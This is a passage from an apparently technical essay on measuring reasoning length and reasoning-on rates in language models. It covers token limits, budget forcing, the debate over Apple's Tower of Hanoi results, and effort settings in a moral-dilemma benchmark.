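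That limit would be useless for a reasoning model on harder problems. Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B still scored lower on MATH-500 with reasoning than without it at a limit of 2,048 tokens (54.8% against 68.4%), but slightly higher at 4,096 (71.0% against 68.6%). Raising the limit adds tokens only to runs that would otherwise have been cut off, but those are the longest runs, and the added expense can be considerable on a large test.

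Some runs would never finish under any limit. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* reports one serious case of truncation in its tests, in which a Qwen model had begun to produce endless strings of accent marks. Counting that run as a failure is reasonable. An evaluator who finds many cut-off runs should read a few to see whether the model was still working or stuck in a loop.

### Separate budgets for reasoning and answer

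When reasoning and answer share one token limit, long reasoning can leave no room for the answer. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025) divides the total into a reasoning budget and an answer budget. If the model hasn't finished reasoning when the first budget runs out, the software inserts the tag that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer within the second budget. This method did better than cutting responses off at the same total. *Star Elastic* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano models use a similar two-phase method.

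Nie and colleagues tested a version in which the model first tries to answer without reasoning. If it reaches its token limit before finishing, it starts again with reasoning. If that run also reaches its limit, a separate pass with reasoning off reads the unfinished text and answers. On MATH-500, adding this final pass raised accuracy from 55.0% to 67.2% with a reasoning budget of 2,048 tokens, and from 71.8% to 74.0% with 4,096. The gain was smaller with the larger budget because more runs finished on their own.

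They also tried to show that lost answers aren't the only problem. In one GSM8K test with a total limit of 512 tokens, they reserved the last 256 for the answer, and accuracy was 56.0% with or without the reservation. They conclude that 256 tokens of reasoning are too few to be useful. But the two conditions also had the same average length, 460 tokens, and the same truncation rate, 62.6%. Stopping the reasoning at 256 tokens should have changed both, so the reservation may not have taken effect.

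Separate budgets can also change what a test measures. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives a model one reasoning budget to share among six problems, and a later step that doesn't count towards the budget turns the reasoning into final answers. The budget then limits problem-solving but not writing out the answers. A model could keep solving the problems in the later step, so the researchers withheld the original questions from it. They also checked 300 of the step's outputs and found that it was only formatting answers. Without such a check, the recorded reasoning length could leave out part of the reasoning.

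### Forced answers from unfinished reasoning

Budget forcing is simpler and needs no second budget. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes the basic version, in which the software ends the reasoning at the limit, adds "Final Answer:", and lets the model complete the line.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, tested forced answers with seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Runs that finished within the budget kept their own answers. Average accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off:

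| Reasoning budget | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| 500 tokens | 65.5% |
| 1,500 tokens | 71.7% |
| 4,000 tokens | 75.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 76.8% |
| Full run | 76.9% |

Benchmarks vary widely around this average. With 1,500 tokens, forced answers scored one point below the full run on the medical exam questions in MedQA, but 15 points below it on GPQA-Diamond (72.9% against 88.3%). Forcing an answer therefore reduces the loss in score on hard questions but does not eliminate it.

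Forced answers often work because the model has already settled on its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after the model had first reached its final answer. Models settle early on wrong answers too. *Concise-9B* (2026) forced answers at several points in each run and found that about 59% of the reasoning in runs with wrong answers came after the answer had stopped changing, compared with about 66% in runs with right answers. Much of the natural length may therefore be checking that doesn't change the answer, which is another reason not to treat length as a measure of the work a question needs.

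An evaluator can identify this surplus only afterwards. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared cutting every run at a fixed fraction of its length with using a learned method for detecting when the answer has settled. On unfamiliar datasets, the fixed cuts reduced accuracy more, especially on AIME 2025.

The score also depends on which model gives the forced answer. Wang and colleagues passed the unfinished reasoning to Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that selects one of several options without writing text. With 1,500 tokens of reasoning, this raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%. But Jev got 68.0% right without seeing any reasoning. The combined score therefore reflects both models' abilities and shouldn't count as the reasoning model's own.

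#### When partial reasoning does worse than none

Unfinished reasoning can also lead a model to a lower score than answering directly. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens four models used without a limit, then allowed them 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. It tested both normal reasoning and an instruction to answer directly, with a separate limit for each. On AIME problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% when it answered directly and 17% when it reasoned with half its usual tokens. At the 10% limit, Gemini 3 Flash scored 67% when it answered directly and 17% when it reasoned. Grok 4.1 was the exception, still scoring 83% with reasoning at that limit.

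Su and colleagues suggest that cutting off a model's reasoning leaves it in an inconsistent state, from which it invents a conclusion. That may happen, but they don't describe any step that makes the model answer after it is cut off. Many of these runs may have contained no answer, in which case their scores show ordinary truncation. The percentages also all fit a set of only 30 problems, so 53% against 17% would be 16 problems against 5.

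Su and colleagues leave the explanation of Grok's result to future work. One possibility is that the limit didn't restrict Grok's hidden reasoning. Guedes de Souza and Panisson left models such as OpenAI's o1 out of their study because of this risk.

An experiment in *The Coupling Tax* is better evidence that partial reasoning can mislead a model, because the model still had enough tokens to answer. Qwen3-8B wrote 256 tokens of reasoning about each GSM8K problem, then read that text with reasoning off and had another 256 tokens to answer. The unfinished reasoning lowered accuracy to 67.6%, from 87.0% when the model answered directly within 256 tokens. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that an abandoned attempt can continue to mislead a model.

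Wang and colleagues found the opposite on average, with 500 tokens of reasoning raising forced-answer accuracy by 12 points. Much of the difference is probably due to what the models could do without reasoning first. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B could still work through the problem in its answer, using about 147 tokens, whereas a model forced to pick an option immediately can do little more than guess from what it knows.

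Their results also show both effects. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna a passage from the first tenth of another model's reasoning. Compared with Luna's answers to the question alone, this corrected 10.2% of all answers and spoiled 7.4%. A passage from the end of the reasoning corrected 24.2% and spoiled 5.1%. The two effects of early reasoning thus nearly cancel out, and either can be larger for a given model and benchmark.

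### Cutting a model off and training it to be brief

A model cut off by a limit at about 2,000 tokens and a model that has learned to finish in about 2,000 tokens may have similar average lengths but perform very differently. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained several models to be brief, including a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that, before this training, averaged 6,132 tokens and scored 62.4% across four mathematics benchmarks.

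The researchers used modified forms of GRPO to train two versions of this model to write shorter responses. When a correct response exceeds a length target, both methods discourage text that is hesitant, as judged from the model's own probabilities. One version averaged 1,886 tokens and scored 61.0%, and the other averaged 2,026 tokens and scored 62.3%. The training removed about two-thirds of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

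A token limit is a much cruder way to shorten responses than training a model to be brief. Under Nie and colleagues' limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,706 tokens on MATH-500 and scored 54.8%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that Zeng and colleagues trained to be brief averaged 1,462 tokens on the same benchmark and scored 94.2%. The two teams ran and scored their tests separately, so the size of this gap is only a rough guide to the difference between the methods.

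Responses from the trained versions naturally run to about 2,000 tokens. Their lengths can still vary with the question, so they may carry information about it. If a limit of 2,048 tokens cuts off nearly every run of an untrained model, the recorded lengths are nearly all the same, and their average mostly reflects the limit. The truncation rate is enough to distinguish the two cases.

An intermediate approach steers the model towards a target length while it writes. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) gives examples of problems that a model solved when steered but failed under budget forcing with the same reasoning budget. These examples are illustrations selected by the researchers, so they don't show how often steering helps.

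Token limits can also exaggerate the benefits of training for brevity. Zeng and colleagues tested their own models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME before training, so the limit must have cut off many of its runs. After one form of the training, its average score over the four benchmarks rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. The gain may come from better reasoning, from more runs finishing within the limit, or from both.

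The same problem affects their comparison with much larger models, in which they report that their method can outperform Gemini 3.1 Pro at matched reasoning lengths. Two of the large models, from Qwen and Kimi, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solved none of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,020 tokens and solved 10%. These figures suggest that a 2,048-token limit cut the large models off on most problems, while the small ones had learned to finish in about that length and could use up to 8,192 tokens if needed.

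## Do models reason less on the hardest problems?

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning gets longer as problems get harder, up to a point, and then gets shorter. They took this as evidence of a fundamental limit in reasoning models. Critics responded the same month, mostly by explaining why the models had lost accuracy on the hardest puzzles, but that doesn't explain why the reasoning got shorter. If models reason only briefly on the hardest problems, anyone who uses length to measure difficulty will mistake those problems for easy ones.

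### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems that they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks must move from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, with no disk ever resting on a smaller one
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too
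- Blocks World, in which stacks of blocks must be rearranged into a given pattern

A program checked each answer move by move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort, DeepSeek-R1, a distilled 32-billion-parameter version of R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 responses per puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. All of these models are now old, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

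Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, it mostly began at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. Reasoning length rose with puzzle size until around the point where accuracy collapsed, then fell. Most responses ended well below the token limit, so Shojaee and colleagues argue that the models could have kept reasoning but reasoned less anyway.

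The fall was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI doesn't show o3-mini's reasoning, so outsiders can't read the traces where the effect was clearest. In Claude's traces, the researchers found that on the hardest puzzles the model often fixed on an early wrong solution and used up its remaining tokens without recovering, which doesn't look like reduced effort.

### Output limits and lost accuracy

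To move N disks, a solver has to move the top N − 1, move the largest, and then move the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and Apple prompted the models to write out every move.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, a complete answer uses up the limit as follows:

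| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Left for reasoning, out of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 61,450 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 53,770 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 23,050 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | None |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | None |

A complete Tower of Hanoi answer doesn't fit within the token limit for puzzles with 13 or more disks, so failures on those puzzles are not evidence about reasoning. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, as it did in Apple's larger puzzles. A model that recognised this would still have scored zero.

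Shojaee and colleagues' revised version leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They stand by their finding of an accuracy collapse, which begins at much smaller sizes. An eight-disk answer uses about 4% of the token limit, and the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes before the limit and suggests that models stop writing before they have to. But stopping early can't explain an illegal move near the start of the list.

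On the Tower of Hanoi, a likelier explanation is that a long answer offers more chances for error. If each token is right with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, an eight-disk answer is completely right 77% of the time, a ten-disk answer 36% and a twelve-disk answer 2%. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors fit real results poorly. They propose instead that small errors build up in the mechanism a model uses to pick out relevant earlier tokens, until one output token comes out wrong. Their formula has two adjustable parameters. With one of them set to 2, it becomes:

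accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task and r is the noise in each step. If r is set so that a model solves 95% of seven-disk puzzles, the formula predicts 52% for eight disks, 17% for nine and 5% for ten. Accuracy declines smoothly with c, but because each extra disk doubles c, a chart by number of disks seems to show a sudden collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models. It fit well in most cases but failed completely in one.

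Accumulating errors don't explain everything in Apple's results. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks. If errors built up as the model wrote, the first should have come at about the same move in both cases. And an 11-move River Crossing solution is too short for many errors to accumulate.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They did very well, using under 5,000 tokens, though in too few trials for a reliable score. This shows that a model can produce the procedure, which is in many textbooks, but not that it can carry it out. When Shojaee and colleagues put the procedure in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. Breaking up the work appears to help more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025)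 reports an error-free solution to a million-step Tower of Hanoi task, in which the model chose one move per call and was given a simple rule for choosing it.

### Why the reasoning might get shorter

None of this explains the falling token counts. A token limit only cuts off runs that reach it, so many runs would end at 64,000 tokens rather than earlier. Accumulated errors make answers wrong but don't shorten the reasoning.

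The model may give up without finding a solution. It may also cut its work short because the answer would be very long. Lawsen quotes a Tower of Hanoi response, from a replication posted on Twitter, in which the model stopped "to avoid making this too long". Or the model may stop working through individual moves and describe the general rule instead, which takes about as many tokens for 12 disks as for five.

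These explanations make different predictions about a puzzle with a short answer. An evaluator could give a model the ten-disk puzzle and ask only for the position of the disks after move 600 of the shortest solution:

| Explanation | Reasoning about the position after move 600 | What the traces should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives up | Stays short, and the answer is usually wrong | Abandoned attempts followed by a guess |
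| The model avoids a long answer | Gets longer again | Remarks about the length of the list |
| The model uses a general rule | Stays short, and the answer is usually right | The rule or a program |

Puzzles whose answers stay short as they get harder would also help. Shojaee and colleagues report that reasoning length rises and then falls for most combinations of model and puzzle. If this happens in River Crossing with up to five pairs, where answers are short, answer length can hardly be the reason. The grid puzzles in *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) would make an even better test. Most of the boards grow only from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10, but solving them takes a much longer chain of deductions.

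The fall could also be partly due to how Shojaee and colleagues selected responses, since they analysed only those that followed the requested format, including a list of moves. If this excluded runs that reached the limit before answering, probably most often on the largest puzzles, the average could fall even if the model wrote just as much. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because they report that most responses were well below the limit, but a count of excluded responses at each puzzle size would show whether it contributed.

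### Retests with shorter answers

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, ran a test close to the one in the table. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, asked for a fixed number of further moves, and repeated this from the new position. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks.

The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Tokens per request rose with the number of disks while the model could solve the puzzle, then fell. Each request called for only a few moves, so avoiding a long answer is a poor explanation for the fall. The researchers conclude that the model implicitly recognises that the task is beyond it.

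Ten trials per size are too few to support that conclusion. The averages also come from different mixes of requests. A trial that fails on its first request contributes only that request, while a successful trial contributes requests from the whole puzzle. If the opening position, the most familiar one, takes less reasoning than later positions, the average will fall when trials start failing early, even if the model reasons just as much about each position.

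The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. This pair did worse, struggling with four or more disks, but its token use stayed high on puzzles it couldn't solve. It often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues infer that the copies took the puzzle to be solvable. The exchange may have continued simply because nothing stopped it while the moves were legal, in which case the token count reflects the harness more than the model.

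*Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes another model that repeated itself instead of stopping early. The model was given an 18-disk puzzle in which the number of moves per disk had to follow the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). No solution exists, because all but the largest disk must move at least twice. The model suspected that the puzzle was impossible, then repeatedly wrote the same sentence about missing a key insight. This is a single case, but it shows that models don't always reason briefly on impossible problems.

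#### Size and difficulty

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated River Crossing using only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, without using many tokens. The versions with four or five pairs and a boat for three were the hardest, because very few sequences of crossings work. Gemini had its lowest success rates on these versions and reasoned longest on them, whereas Apple's reading predicts less reasoning on the hardest problems.

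This result also shows a weakness in charts that use puzzle size to measure difficulty. If an evaluator moves from five pairs with a boat for three to six pairs with a boat for four, the puzzle gets larger but easier. Reasoning length should fall, and a chart by number of pairs would make that look like reduced effort. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found something similar with GPT-5.2, whose token use levelled off as it searched increasingly long lists for the largest number. Its accuracy stayed nearly perfect, so longer reasoning was unnecessary.

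### Unsolved problems and 2026 models

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, tested newer models on much harder material. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, contains 113 mathematics problems, of which only ten have known solutions. Those ten form level 0. The researchers sorted the unsolved problems into levels 1 to 3 by their own judgement, with level 3 reserved for problems whose solution would be a major breakthrough. The table gives the average number of output tokens in failed runs, in thousands:

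| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |

For Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, the average length of failed runs fell at each successive level. The drop after level 0 is the least reliable because each model's level 0 average covers only seven failed runs, from one attempt at each of ten problems. From level 1 to level 3, average length fell by 10% to 18% for these three models and by about 13% for GLM 5.1, but rose by 19% for Kimi K2.6. These lengths include the final answers, so a different mix of answer types at each level could account for some of the changes.

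Models still worked at length in the shorter runs. Even at level 3, failed runs averaged between about 20,000 and 74,000 tokens. Wang, Motwani and colleagues also searched the visible reasoning for keywords that mark a change of strategy. GLM 5.1 changed strategy 1.04 times per 1,000 tokens at level 0 and 3.00 times at level 3. Given its average length over all runs at each level, that is roughly 60 changes per problem at level 0 and 180 at level 3. The researchers suggest that models give up on each approach sooner when a problem is harder. If so, models can search more widely while using fewer tokens, and it is misleading to describe the shorter runs as reduced effort.

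Even when a model reasons less on the hardest problems, its failed attempts can be much longer than its successful ones. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tests models on turning a logic textbook into formal statements. Claude Opus 4.6's median failed attempt had four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its median successful one. That comparison pools different items, so much of the gap may come from differences in their difficulty.

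### Failed attempts at the same problem

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* appears from its title to contradict Apple's finding. It reanalyses data on people that several other teams had collected, together with the model data that de Varda and colleagues released. It covers six open-weight reasoning models and three tasks:

- H-ARC, with 400 visual grid puzzles
- INTUIT, with 144 questions about everyday physical and social situations
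- Cortes, with 86 questions about relations between things

The study separates two ways in which difficulty could affect length. A model may write more on puzzles that take people longer, and on H-ARC the models did, though only weakly (correlations of 0.16 to 0.30). It may also write more or less when an attempt is failing. To isolate this second effect, the study fitted an equation that gives every puzzle its own typical length:

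log t = puzzle + agent + β × c + β′ × c × m + error

Here t is a person's time in seconds or a model's reasoning length in tokens, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The "agent" term accounts for some models being wordier than others. β describes how right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle differ in length for people, and β′ is how much that difference changes for models.

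On H-ARC, β′ was −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50), so people and models clearly differed. When the two groups were fitted separately, people's right attempts took about 27% longer than their wrong attempts at the same puzzle, while models' wrong attempts were about 26% longer than their right ones. INTUIT showed the same pattern, although the result for people alone was not statistically significant. On Cortes, each model made only five to eight errors, and the direction of the models' result depended on whether the study fitted them separately or together with people.

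The title's claim about people is a little too strong, because some people stopped early on H-ARC. The median number of grid changes was 16 in the fastest quarter of wrong attempts and 79 in the slowest. But the data don't identify participants, so we can't tell whether a person worked less on the puzzles they failed or people who generally worked less also failed more.

Each model made only one scored attempt at each puzzle, so comparing attempts at the same puzzle means comparing different models. The models that failed a puzzle wrote more, relative to their usual length, than those that solved it. This doesn't show that a single model's failed runs are longer than its successful runs at the same puzzle, which *ShorterBetter* did find for two small models.

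Repetition may lengthen a failing trace without causing the failure. On Cortes, wrong traces contained more repetition than correct ones of similar length. But when Maniparambil and colleagues inserted repeated reasoning into partly completed correct solutions to other puzzles, they found no measurable effect on accuracy.

The study can't settle whether models reason less on the hardest problems. The 26% figure excludes puzzles that every model failed, because they have no successful attempts to compare with. The drop in reasoning length that Apple reported occurs mostly where accuracy is near zero, so there are few or no successful attempts for this comparison to use.

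Both findings could be true of the same model. Suppose a model averages 12,000 tokens when it solves the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi and 18,000 when it fails, and that it always fails the 12-disk puzzle, after about 9,000 tokens. Its failed attempts at the eight-disk puzzle are longer than its successful ones, but it reasons least on the 12-disk puzzle, which is harder. An evaluator who ranked the puzzles by reasoning length would wrongly conclude that the 12-disk puzzle is easier.

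## How settings and definitions change the reasoning-on rate

The reasoning-on rate can vary greatly with details that evaluators may not think to report. This can make it hard to compare between tests, although it looks simpler to compare than reasoning length because a response either contains reasoning or doesn't. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the same 18 questions in two tests, both at maximum effort. The model reasoned in 22% of its runs in one test and 68% in the other.

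The reasoning-on rate also depends on what counts as reasoning, because a model with its reasoning switched off can still work through a problem in its answer. An evaluator who counts how often something appears in the reasoning text has to decide whether to divide by all runs or only by those with reasoning.

### A test with one-letter answers

Won and colleagues' test uses dilemmas that no rule settles, such as loyalty against fairness or confidentiality against care. The model chooses between two options by answering with a single letter, A or B. It answers each dilemma 40 times, and the researchers swap the order of the options in half the runs so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for a preference for one value.

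They summarise the choices with an index called extremity:

extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of runs in which the model chose a particular side of the dilemma. A model that always picks the same side scores 1, and a model that splits its choices evenly scores 0. A model that always answers B also scores 0, because swapping the options makes B stand for each side equally often. The researchers call this position lock. They count a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter is the same in both orders.

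When the researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash through software that left little room for reasoning, it was position-locked on all 18 dilemmas and its extremity was 0.06. When they sent requests directly to DeepSeek and allowed reasoning, it was locked on four dilemmas and its extremity was 0.63. Without the check for position lock, the low extremity in the first setup would have looked like neutrality about values.

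The evidence from Claude Opus 4.8 is weaker. Its extremity rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when the researchers switched from Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program, to direct requests, but reasoning was off in both cases. Allowing reasoning at maximum effort left extremity almost unchanged, at 0.64, while the number of locked dilemmas fell from seven to four. A model with no preference would appear locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas by chance, so this drop could easily be noise.

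The researchers call that last condition "reasoning-enabled", but Opus 4.8 reasoned in only 127 of its 720 runs and never reasoned on nine of the 18 dilemmas. The label describes what the researchers requested, so readers need the reasoning-on rate to know how often the model reasoned.

### Five effort settings

Won and colleagues expected critics to object that the models hadn't had enough room to reason, so they tested Claude Opus 5, a later model, at each of its five effort settings, with the dilemmas translated into English. All 3,600 responses ended naturally within the 8,192-token limit, so truncation can't explain any of the differences.

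| Effort | Runs with reasoning | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 720 | 0.0% | 0.0–0.5% | 0.947 |
| Medium | 0 of 720 | 0.0% | 0.0–0.5% | 0.961 |
| High | 24 of 720 | 3.3% | 2.3–4.9% | 0.956 |
| Xhigh | 81 of 720 | 11.2% | 9.1–13.8% | 0.925 |
| Max | 157 of 720 | 21.8% | 18.9–25.0% | 0.936 |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude always reasons at xhigh and max, yet Opus 5 skipped reasoning in 89% of runs at xhigh and 78% at max. Asking for a single-letter answer may have discouraged reasoning. The counting method could also matter, because the study describes its count in one place as runs that spent reasoning tokens and in another as runs with visible thinking. The two can differ when a provider withholds the reasoning text.

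#### What the confidence intervals cover

The researchers calculated the intervals with Wilson's method, which works better than the usual textbook formula when a rate is near zero. If p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs, then:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If the model reasons in 157 of 720 runs, the centre is about 22% and the half-width about 3 percentage points. If it reasons in 0 of 720 runs at low effort, the textbook formula would give an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply certainty that the model never reasons at that setting. Wilson's method gives an interval that extends up to 0.5%.

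The intervals at medium, high, xhigh and max don't overlap, so the rise with effort is very unlikely to be chance. But the intervals were calculated as if the 720 runs were independent, and the runs are 40 attempts at each of 18 dilemmas. The 157 runs with reasoning could be nearly every run on four dilemmas, or eight or nine runs on each of the 18. Opus 4.8's runs were closer to the first pattern, with reasoning in 32 of 40 runs on one dilemma and in no runs on nine others.

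Uneven rates like these make the intervals slightly too wide for repeats of the same 18 dilemmas. The intervals are probably much too narrow for a new set of dilemmas, because the number that prompt reasoning might be two or seven.

#### Why the choices barely changed

Extremity stayed between 0.925 and 0.961 while the reasoning-on rate rose from 0% to 21.8%, and the model was locked on a letter for at most one dilemma at any setting. Won and colleagues conclude that, for this model and these prompts, higher effort does not change how consistently the model chooses or whether it is locked on a letter.

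An extremity of about 0.94 means the model chose the same side in about 97% of runs. It did this even at low effort, where it never reasoned, so reasoning could hardly have made its choices more consistent. Extremity also would not reveal a complete reversal, because a model that switched from nearly always choosing loyalty to nearly always choosing fairness would get the same score.

The published counts allow a partial check for reversals. The researchers designated one side of each dilemma as the reference. Across all dilemmas and both option orders, the number of runs in which Opus 5 chose the reference side varied by no more than 31 between settings. A complete reversal on one dilemma would change that number by nearly 40, so reversals could have happened only if they largely cancelled out.

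The sweep is also a weak test of how reasoning affects a choice. Even at maximum effort, 563 of the 720 runs had no reasoning, so comparing low with max mostly compares runs without reasoning to each other. If reasoning reversed the choice in one in ten of the runs where it occurred, only about 16 of the 720 choices would change. Comparing runs with and without reasoning on the same dilemma at the same setting would be more informative.

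#### More runs with reasoning, not deeper reasoning

Won and colleagues point out that the sweep raised the probability that the model reasons, not the depth of its reasoning. They don't report how long the reasoning was. If it averaged 300 tokens whenever it occurred, at both high and max, the average over all 720 runs would rise from 10 tokens at high to 65 at max only because the model reasoned more often.

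Average reasoning length among runs with reasoning can even fall. Suppose the 24 runs with reasoning at high effort averaged 600 tokens, and max effort added 133 in which the model had only a weak tendency to reason and wrote just 150 tokens. The average would fall to 219 tokens. An evaluator could mistake this for shallower reasoning, even if the original 24 runs hadn't changed.

### Why the same model reasoned in 22% or 68% of runs

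In a separate batch, also at maximum effort, Opus 5 reasoned in 492 of 720 runs, or 68.3%. That is about three times the rate in the sweep, on the same dilemmas. There were two main differences:

- The dilemmas were in Korean, the language in which the researchers had written them, and not in English.
- The requests explicitly asked for adaptive reasoning, whereas the requests in the sweep left that parameter out.

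The second difference shouldn't matter if the settings work as described, because Opus 5 uses adaptive reasoning by default. But the researchers changed both at once, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap comes from each. Running the English dilemmas with the parameter and the Korean ones without it would separate their effects. The token limit also differed slightly (8,000 in this batch and 8,192 in the sweep), but this probably doesn't explain the gap, since no run in the sweep reached the limit.

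Won and colleagues isolated the effect of translation in Opus 4.8 by running both versions of the dilemmas in the same session with the same reasoning settings.

| Model, at maximum effort | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 of 717 (20.9%) | 562 of 720 (78.1%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 492 of 720 (68.3%) | 157 of 720 (21.8%), parameter left out |

Opus 4.8 reasoned more often in English on 16 of the 18 dilemmas and less often on none, so a few unusual items can't explain the difference. Nor can a tendency to reason more on longer prompts, because the English prompts were shorter, with a median of 144 tokens compared with 221 for the Korean ones. A change in Anthropic's servers is also unlikely to explain it, because the Korean rate had been similar eight days earlier, at 17.6%.

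Which Opus model reasoned more often depended on the language. The newer model, Opus 5, reasoned more than three times as often as Opus 4.8 in Korean but less than a third as often in English, although the missing parameter makes the English comparison less reliable.

The result for Opus 4.8 also makes it harder to treat the reasoning-on rate as a measure of difficulty. Translation may make a dilemma a little clearer or more confusing, but it is unlikely to have made these dilemmas almost four times as demanding in English. Whether the model reasons must therefore depend partly on the wording of the request.

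### Reasoning when reasoning is off

A rate based on reasoning blocks misses anything a model works out in its answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how often this happens. They tested six models on yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended mathematics problems, with reasoning switched off. (Gemini 3 Flash has no off position, so they used its "minimal" setting.)

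They treat everything a model writes before its final answer as possible reasoning, and measure it in three ways:

- The empty-thinking rate is the share of responses that contain nothing except the answer.
- Question–pre-answer relevance is how closely the earlier text relates to the question. A separate model turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the lists. A response with no earlier text scores 0.
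- The explicit inference rate is the share of responses whose earlier text contains at least one step of inference, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judges this without seeing which model wrote the text, which setting it used or what it finally answered.

One question was what share of GDP the United States spent on its military in 2017. Before choosing the right option, Qwen3-235B wrote only "The correct answer is:", which has a relevance of 0.31. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that the share was around 3% to 3.5% and based its conclusion on that, for a relevance of 0.90. But text that only repeats the question can also have high relevance, so Lei and colleagues base their conclusions about reasoning on the other two measures.

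The next table gives the explicit inference rate with reasoning off. In the right-hand column, the prompt also told the model to give the final answer directly without any reasoning.

| Question type | Reasoning off | Off, with strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Two of the smaller Qwen models produced about three-quarters of the responses, so these percentages mostly describe those models. But the result for open-ended questions also holds for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote explicit inference in 99.9% of its open-ended responses with reasoning disabled. An evaluator who counted only reasoning blocks would find almost no reasoning in the same data.

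Lei and colleagues call this persistence "thinking inertia", but the name fits the right-hand column better than the middle one. The prompt for the middle column asked only for a final answer in a marked box and didn't forbid an explanation. Writing out a solution to a mathematics problem is normal, and the off switch controls only the separate reasoning. The 62.0% in the right-hand column is better evidence that models keep reasoning when told not to.

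The explicit inference rate also doesn't measure how much a model reasons, because one line of arithmetic counts as much as a page of it. Counting a single line makes the rate much broader than the keyword search in *AdaptThink*, which misses plain calculations because they contain no words such as "wait". The two definitions could give very different rates on the same responses.

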